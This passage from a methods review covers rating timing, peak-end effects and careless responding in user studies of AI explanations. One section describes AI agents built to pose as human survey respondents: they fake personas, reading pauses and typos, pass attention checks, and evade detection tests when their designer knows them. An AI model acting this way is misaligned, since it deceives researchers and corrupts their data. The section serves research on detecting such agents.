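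The end ratings also averaged lower than the immediate ones (2.81 against 3.28), the opposite of the result with weekday puzzles. One difference is that people gave a separate end rating for each type of block, so hard blocks could not dominate the rating of easy ones. That could explain why the end ratings were not higher, but not why they were lower.

Studies of reading to learn have also produced different patterns. Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues (2025) gave 100 learners three units of different complexity, in rising or falling order (*The Distorting Influence of Primacy Effects on Reporting Cognitive Load*). The rating of the first unit, not the most complex one, best predicted the overall rating. In two other studies, Krieglstein, Wesenberg and colleagues had 103 school pupils and 144 university students read two texts about the United Nations (*Single-item or multiple-item scales?*).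 Immediate ratings averaged higher than the overall rating when readers rated a single statement about how complex the content was, but the two did not differ when they used a scale of several items.

Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct end ratings. Whether they are higher or lower than ratings given after each task depends on the task, on what the question covers, and perhaps on the number of items.

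### The case against rating after every task

Frequent ratings might interfere with the task, because people who know that another rating is coming have to keep track of their effort while they work. *Evaluation of children's cognitive load in processing and storage*, in which children gave ratings after each list in a memory test, could not rule out that the ratings distracted them.

The weekday puzzle results show no sign that rating each task harms performance. Students solved 27% of the complex puzzles in van Gog's second experiment, where they rated every one, and 23% in the fourth, where they gave no rating until the end. However, the two experiments used different students, and the puzzles were unrelated to each other. Interruptions could do more harm when people are gradually working out how an AI system behaves. Repeatedly asking them whether an explanation was clear might also prompt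 them to study it more closely.

A second worry is that people base each rating on their previous one. Krieglstein, Schmitz and colleagues (2025), in *How a first impression biases cognitive load assessments*, tested this in three experiments with 267 students in total. Each student solved three weekday puzzles and rated the complexity of each on four nine-point items. Within each experiment, all students got the same second puzzle, but some got an easier first puzzle than others.

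| Second puzzle | Rating after the easier first puzzle | Rating after the harder first puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 3.03 | 3.17 |
| Hard | 5.25 | 5.36 |
| Easy | 1.30 | 1.73 |

Only the difference in the last row was significant. The researchers doubt that anchoring on the first answer fully explains it. Students who had just given a medium puzzle a low rating had little room to rate an easy one lower, while those who had started with a hard puzzle had plenty. Even if anchoring caused the whole difference, it was 0.43 points on a nine-point scale, much less than the 1.48 points between immediate and end ratings in van Gog's first experiment. Varying the order of questions would stop the effect from favouring one explanation.

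Immediate ratings can also drift during a session. Ashburner and Risko found that effort ratings rose by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points over the 32 blocks, after accounting for reading time and errors. People may have been getting tired, or they may have been trying to read faster, since their reading times fell and their errors increased. Either way, questions that always come late in a study will tend to get higher effort ratings.

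The best argument for an overall rating is that it may measure something the average of the immediate ratings misses. If people experience a series of questions as one task, it is reasonable to ask them about the whole series. Someone deciding whether to use an explanation again probably relies on what they remember of it, and one very frustrating case may matter more to them than five easy ones. The end rating could then predict their decision better than the average, even if it is a worse record of how hard each question felt. None of these studies tested this, but a researcher could collect both kinds of rating and later let people choose which explanation to use for a new set of questions.

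## Recency and inattention in long sessions

The weekday puzzles took about six minutes, and their order had no significant effect on the final effort rating. Usability tests can last much longer. In a two-hour test of hearing-aid software, people's final judgment was most closely related to the effort they had reported near the end. The study is small, and its conclusion is stronger than its evidence supports. A large medical trial provides stronger evidence that the end of an experience affects how people judge it, but it also shows that the effect can be modest.

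### Two hours with hearing-aid software

Hassenzahl and Sandweg (2004), in *From Mental Effort to Perceived Usability*, tested a new version of a program for configuring hearing aids on 21 people, most of them audiologists. After each of nine tasks, participants rated their mental effort from 0 to 150 and updated their previous ratings of the software on two pairs of opposites, such as "cumbersome – efficient". At the end they rated the software on seven such pairs, and the average was their final usability score.

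The analysis covers seven of the nine tasks. The researchers left out the first, in which people just looked around, and the ninth, because people knew it was the last rating and might have summed up the whole session. The "last task" in the results is therefore the eighth, and everyone did one more before giving the final score.

| Effort measure | Correlation with final usability score | Correlation with average of usability ratings during the session |
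|---|---|---|
| Last task counted | −.49 | −.28 |
| Average of all seven tasks | −.42 | −.42 |
| Average without the last one | −.36 | −.41 |
| Rise in effort over the session | −.38 | −.47 |

Hassenzahl and Sandweg conclude that the final score mainly reflects the most recent experience, because recent details come to mind more easily.

They dropped two people from the analysis because their data "artificially inflated the correlations", leaving 19. (The paper's table prints N = 9, but its other statistics fit 19.) Dropping them was probably cautious with respect to the size of the correlations. But the argument depends on the gap between −.49 and −.36, and the paper doesn't report how the exclusions changed that gap.

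The gap between the two correlations is small for a sample of 19 people. The 95% interval runs from about −.77 to −.05 for the first correlation and from −.70 to .11 for the second. If effort on the last task was moderately related to effort on the others, a gap this large would arise by chance about half the time.

The researchers' interpretation has some support, because an average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating and should have had the stronger correlation if all tasks counted equally. But they don't report the correlation for each of the other six tasks, and one of those might have been as strong as the eighth task's.

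### The peak-end rule

Research on remembered pain offers a more specific account of what people take away from an episode. According to the peak-end rule, memory roughly follows the worst moment and the last moments, and the length of the episode hardly counts:

remembered pain ≈ (worst pain + final pain) / 2

Suppose the pain of a procedure peaks at 8 out of 10 and is at 6 when the procedure ends. A second procedure is identical but continues for five more minutes at 2. The second involves more total pain, but the rule gives it a score of 5 and the first a score of 7.

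*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes an experiment in which people rated their feelings throughout pleasant and unpleasant films, some three times as long as others. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings predicted their overall judgments of the films well, and including the films' length did not improve the prediction. In 1996 Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney or gall stones broken up. The patients marked their pain every minute and later judged the total. Their judgments were strongly related to the worst pain and to the pain of the last three minutes.

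Forgetting could also make endings count more. Shadmehr (2013) raises this possibility about an earlier experiment with cold water, where memory of the early part may have faded by the time people gave their judgment. If memories fade steadily, a terrible moment near the start should count for little, whereas under the peak-end rule it still counts fully. With steady fading, the ending should also lose most of its advantage after a few days, when all parts of the episode are about equally old.

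*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 682 patients, which tested whether a less painful ending makes people remember the procedure as less unpleasant. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which hurts less than the rest of the procedure. Staff opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only at the final stage, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then. Patients rated their pain every minute, and rated their total discomfort after the sedatives had worn off.

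| Average, from 0 to 10 | Usual ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The gentler ending therefore did improve the memory, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The correlations are less favourable to the rule. Remembered discomfort correlated at .56 with average pain, .44 with the worst pain, .33 with final pain and .10 with duration. Even if worst and final pain were unrelated to each other, the best possible combination of them would reach only

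√(0.44² + 0.33²) = 0.55

The figure would be lower if the two were moderately related, which seems likely. A plain average predicted these memories at least as well as the peak and the end together. But length mattered very little, which is consistent with the rule.

Pain in the first three minutes correlated with remembered pain at .32, almost the same correlation as for final pain. This is some evidence against early pain steadily fading from memory, although patients who hurt early may also have hurt later. Nearly nine in ten patients had received midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, so people who are fully awake might weigh early and late moments differently.

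The trial also offers some evidence on whether a final rating predicts later choices better than ratings given along the way, which the puzzle studies could not test. About half the patients had another colonoscopy over the following years. The discomfort they remembered significantly predicted who returned, but the pain they recorded during the procedure did not. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it mildest. Medical advice also affects who returns, and Redelmeier and colleagues did not test whether memory was a significantly better predictor than recorded pain. Still, a researcher who wants to know whether people will use an explanation again has some reason to ask for a final rating as well.

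### Why the puzzles showed no order effect

| | Weekday puzzles | Hearing-aid software | Colonoscopy trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | about 6 minutes | about 2 hours | about 27 minutes |
| What people rated at the end | their own effort | the software's usability | total discomfort |
| People in the analysis | 43, about 11 per order | 19 | 682, in two groups |
| Researchers varied the ending | yes | not reported | yes |
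| Effect of the ending | not significant | suggested by a correlation | small but clear |

These results may not conflict, because the puzzle experiment was far too small to reliably detect an effect as small as the one in the colonoscopy trial. A study needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The subject matter probably isn't the whole explanation. *The experience of effort in ADHD*, a review, cites studies that also found peak-end effects in ratings of mental effort.

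The session with the hearing-aid software was about 20 times as long as the puzzles, so people had more time to forget. But there are other explanations for its result, and the study can't separate them:

- People learn a program as they use it, and may reasonably judge it by how it works for them now. The early struggles would then count less even if they remembered them perfectly.
- Someone who is tired or annoyed near the end may give worse ratings to both the latest task and the software.
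- The eighth task may have involved a function that audiologists especially care about. The paper doesn't mention varying the order of tasks.

An experiment could separate forgetting from the importance of a particular task by varying task order and session length. Asking some people for their final rating a day later would help rule out the effect of a passing mood.

Most studies of AI explanations in the earlier sections took 12 to 20 minutes, so the puzzle and colonoscopy studies are probably a better guide to them than a two-hour usability test. Recency is a bigger worry when professionals test a system for a whole afternoon.

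### Careless answers

A final questionnaire also comes when people are most likely to have stopped reading the questions. Careless responding means answering without regard to a question's content. According to *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023), Bowling and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an online questionnaire can have up to 176 items before more than 10% of people answer more than a fifth of them carelessly.

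Welz and Alfons developed a method for finding the point at which a person stops paying attention. A neural network learns how answers normally fit together, for example that people who say they worry a lot also tend to say they are tense. It then reconstructs each person's answers, less accurately when the answers are random. A second measure tracks repeated answers or patterns. The method searches for an item after which either the reconstruction error or this second measure changes abruptly.

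They applied it to a 300-item personality test that about 21,000 people had taken online. Depending on the strictness of the threshold, it flagged 0.8% to 3.8% of people, and the change came around item 145 on average. One person had answered 5-5-3-3-3 repeatedly for the first half. The true share of careless people was higher, because an earlier researcher had already removed 1,455 who gave long runs of identical answers, and the method can't detect someone who was careless throughout.

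Inattention affects shorter questionnaires too. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) gave 1,112 Turkish students a paper questionnaire in class, with a research assistant in the room, for *More than just noise*. The students were instructed in item 26 to choose "Neutral", and 11.33% did not. But Markle and Wang (2026) found in *Myths and realities* that low-effort answering was rare in a national study of college students. The rate seems to depend heavily on the setting and on how researchers define carelessness.

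Final questionnaires about explanations are usually far shorter than 176 items, so the greater risk is probably that people reach them after dozens of similar predictions. Asking after every question has this problem too. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* found that when studies prompted people for ratings on their phones over days or weeks, careless answers increased and ratings became more uniform as the prompts went on.

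Researchers mostly use three kinds of check: an item with an instructed answer, like the one about "Neutral"; long runs of identical answers; and answer times too short for reading. *Careless responding detection revisited* reports that response times have separated careful from careless people very effectively in experiments. But many of these experiments tell people to be careless, and real inattention may be harder to detect. In a laboratory study of 430 people, Kupffer found that those told to answer carelessly differed from a control group on every measure except completion time. Those who were only distracted did not differ from the control group on most measures.

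Identical answers are especially hard to interpret in a short questionnaire. All five satisfaction statements in the heat map study by Baer and colleagues were positive, so a person with one clear impression could honestly choose "agree" five times. Reversing one statement, such as "The explanation left out things I needed", would make five identical answers more suspicious. But reversed items also introduce errors. In the study by Ertuna and colleagues, all six reversed items were among the ten that carelessness distorted most.

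The checks also flag mostly different people. In the personality data, two older consistency checks flagged 140 and 284 participants, but only 11 appeared on both lists.

### Hiding a difference or creating one

Careless answers can hide a real difference between explanations. Suppose attentive people rate one explanation 4.2 out of 5 and another 3.7, and careless people average 3 for both. If a fifth of each group is careless, the averages are 3.96 and 3.56, and the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. The random answers also widen the spread of ratings, which makes the gap harder to detect.

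Careless answers can also create a difference in average ratings between two explanations that attentive people rate equally. Suppose attentive people rate both 4.2 and careless answers average 3. If one explanation is so long that 25% of its readers are careless by the end, compared with 5% for the other, the averages are 3.90 and 4.14. Varying the order doesn't help if each person sees only one explanation.

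Inattention can produce false correlations in a similar way. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* describes how Zorowitz and colleagues found such correlations between psychiatric symptoms and performance on cognitive tasks. Most people report few symptoms, so random clicking raises symptom scores while also lowering task performance. A few careless participants can therefore make symptoms appear linked to poor performance. The correlations shrank with each quality check the researchers added.

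In a study of explanations, the false correlation would usually be positive. Suppose that 90% of participants are attentive, rate their satisfaction at 4.0 on average and answer 80% of the test questions correctly. The other 10% click at random, averaging 3.0 and 50%. Within each group, satisfaction has nothing to do with accuracy, and the standard deviations are 0.7 points and 10 percentage points. The covariance in the combined sample is

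share careless × share attentive × gap in ratings × gap in accuracy = 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.30 = 0.027

Dividing the covariance by the product of the combined sample's standard deviations, 0.76 and 0.135, gives a correlation of .26. The highest correlation between satisfaction and accuracy in the whole sample of the heat map study was slightly lower, at .24. A correlation of that size is weak evidence that satisfied users understand more, though this calculation doesn't show that careless answers produced the heat map study's result.

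The direction of the false correlation depends on attentive people's average rating. The correlation disappears if that average is exactly 3 and becomes negative if it is lower. *Insufficient effort responding* predicts the same shift, because careless answers tend to cluster around the middle of the scale. Removing careless people can therefore strengthen some correlations and weaken others, as happened in both studies reported in *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*.

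### When an AI agent takes the survey

All these checks are designed to catch bored people, and they can miss AI agents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that takes on an invented person's age, education and income, remembers its earlier answers, pauses as if reading, and makes occasional typing mistakes. It passed nearly all of 6,000 attention checks and answered reversed items consistently.

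How often this happens is disputed. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people they met in person. Five of the tests distinguished people from agents well. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of those five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some who failed were probably humans breaking the rules, for instance by pasting text from elsewhere.

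A study funded by Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, found much less. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not human, compared with 16% on Mechanical Turk. Even the flagged responses looked more like the output of older scripts than of modern chatbots. Westwood objected that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool.

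Part of the disagreement is about what to count. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help from agents that take part on their own. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it. Help from a chatbot may be the more common problem. For *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some of them may not have been using AI.

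In a study of explanations, the usual attention checks could increase the share of responses that come from AI agents. Suppose 100 responses come from 70 attentive people, 20 careless people and 10 agents. If the checks remove every careless person but no agents, 80 responses remain and the agents' share rises from 10% to 12.5%. An agent may also read every explanation in full and do well on the test, which would make people look more attentive and capable than they are.

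Zhang and colleagues show that presumed AI answers can change a result. They asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. The average on Mechanical Turk was significantly higher than among people tested in person, but not after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

The most effective single test checked for signs of automated typing, such as an unnaturally even rhythm or too few keystrokes. It flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and nobody who took part in person. Many explanation studies record only clicks, so they can't use it. Asking people to type out the rule they think the AI follows would supply the keystrokes and also test their understanding. Another good test is to hide an instruction in transparent text that only software reads. Researchers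 have to keep changing such tests, because they never caught an agent whose designer knew them all. That agent cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1, so for now using it would lose money.

Narayanan, Lage, Buçinca and their colleagues ran their Mechanical Turk studies between 2018 and 2020, before agents of this kind existed, but such agents could have affected online studies from 2025 and 2026.

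### Three faults behind one rating

Someone who rates their understanding at 3 out of 5 in a final questionnaire may never have looked at the explanation, may have studied it and forgotten it, or may have clicked 3 without reading the question. A low average can come from any of these, and each needs a different remedy.

| Fault | How to detect it | How to design around it |
|---|---|---|
| Never attended to the explanation | Ask about its content straight after it appears | Use a task that requires it, or leave it optional and record who uses it |
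| Has forgotten the explanation | Ask about its content at the end | Collect ratings after each question or block, and say beforehand that they are coming |
| Is not attending to the questions | Include an item with an instructed answer and time each page | Keep the final questionnaire short, or supervise the session |

An ordinary attention check detects only the last fault. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, most people who had passed such a check still missed the hidden instruction.

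Asking the same person about the content twice would give them a reason to memorise it. A researcher can instead ask a random half of participants straight after the explanation and the other half at the end. Suppose that the question has four options, and that 85% answer correctly at first but 55% at the end. Correcting for guesses gives

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 80% and (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40%

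About a fifth of participants never took in the content, and half of those who did could no longer use it by the end. Some of that loss may be due to careless answers to the final questions. Asking an equally long question that requires no memory next to one that does would show how much of the loss is due to carelessness.

If a study needs a final comparison of several explanations, participants should see an example of each before rating them, preferably one they worked with. This reminds them what each explanation was, but not how hard it was to use, so it can't replace ratings collected during the session.

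The faults also require different decisions about whom to exclude. Researchers can reasonably remove people who ignored the questions, provided they set the rules in advance and report how many they removed from each group. People who ignored the explanation should usually stay in. If users can skip an explanation in real life and most do, removing the participants who skipped it would make the explanation look more helpful than it is.
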